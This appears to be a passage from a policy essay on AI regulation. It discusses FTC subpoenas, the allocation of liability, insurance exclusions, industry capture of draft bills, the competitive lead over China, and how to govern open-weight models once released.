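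The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC can treat a false public promise as deception, which makes even a voluntary safety commitment partly enforceable. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order.

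Liability can also fall on the wrong company. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent the harm, since a hospital that buys an AI assistant, for example, can't retrain the model.

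Even when the right company is liable, it may expect to pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cause $10 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. If victims could prove their case and collect only 30% of the time, the company would expect to pay $30 million. It would have no financial reason to buy a $50 million safeguard that prevented the failure, even though the safeguard would spare the public $100 million in expected harm.

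Insurers could correct some of this by charging careless companies more, but they have been wary of covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business whose insurer uses them can no longer count on its ordinary liability policy for claims involving generative AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion loss that counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

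Amodei wants liability to supplement regulation, not replace it. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that liability alone does not give companies the right incentives. That seems right for catastrophes, where the company could not pay the damages. For smaller and more frequent harms, lawsuits may be more effective than a regulator with a few specialists.

### Objections to binding rules

**Capture.** The companies that know most about frontier AI will help write the rules, and may write them to suit themselves. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups ask that the government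 set the standards and that independent audits be compulsory.

This would take the final decision away from companies, but officials would still depend on them for information. Publishing draft bills helps because people outside the legislature can then criticize them. Only lawmakers had seen Anthropic's bill before it leaked, and it drew criticism within days of the leak.

A rule written for today's models may be useless or harmful for next year's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the right policies were hard to design while AI's largest effects still lay ahead and nobody knew what form they would take. Safety advocates concentrated on measures that kept later options open, such as transparency laws.

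The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection, at least for containment and monitoring, because lawmakers now know of specific failures to prevent. They can also write the duty into law and leave the numbers to a standard that experts revise more often. SB 53 lacks such a mechanism and instead requires an agency to report each year on how the law should change. ARI would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

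If American rules slow American companies, Chinese companies may catch up. How much they catch up depends on the kind of rule. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. A 30-day review before every release would delay each model by a month, so the lead would fall to seven months and stay there. But a rule that halved the rate of American progress would eliminate the lead after 16 months if Chinese progress continued at the old rate.

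Mowshowitz endorses Amodei's reply that America has other ways to slow China, such as controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This reply defends a release review better than it defends a speed limit, because a speed limit would probably need a Chinese equivalent before long. Amodei says the two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

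A country without leading developers has difficulty regulating them because they are based abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the companies behind the strongest models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The European Union handles this by applying its rules to any model sold in its market, but a company can avoid those rules by not selling there.

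A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the weights. The committee says that open-weight models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and that Chinese developers are producing more and more of them. For example, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, NIST's centre could assess the model but not withdraw it.

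The best response is to make the requirement strictest before the developer releases the weights. The law could require a developer to show, for example, that the model still can't help with biological weapons after outsiders try to train the knowledge back in. That would bind developers within the law's reach. If a model is released elsewhere, a government can still forbid its own agencies, cloud providers and large businesses to run it. This would limit everyday use but would not stop a criminal with a copy and enough computers. The remaining protection against that person is the defences of likely targets, such as power companies and the laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.
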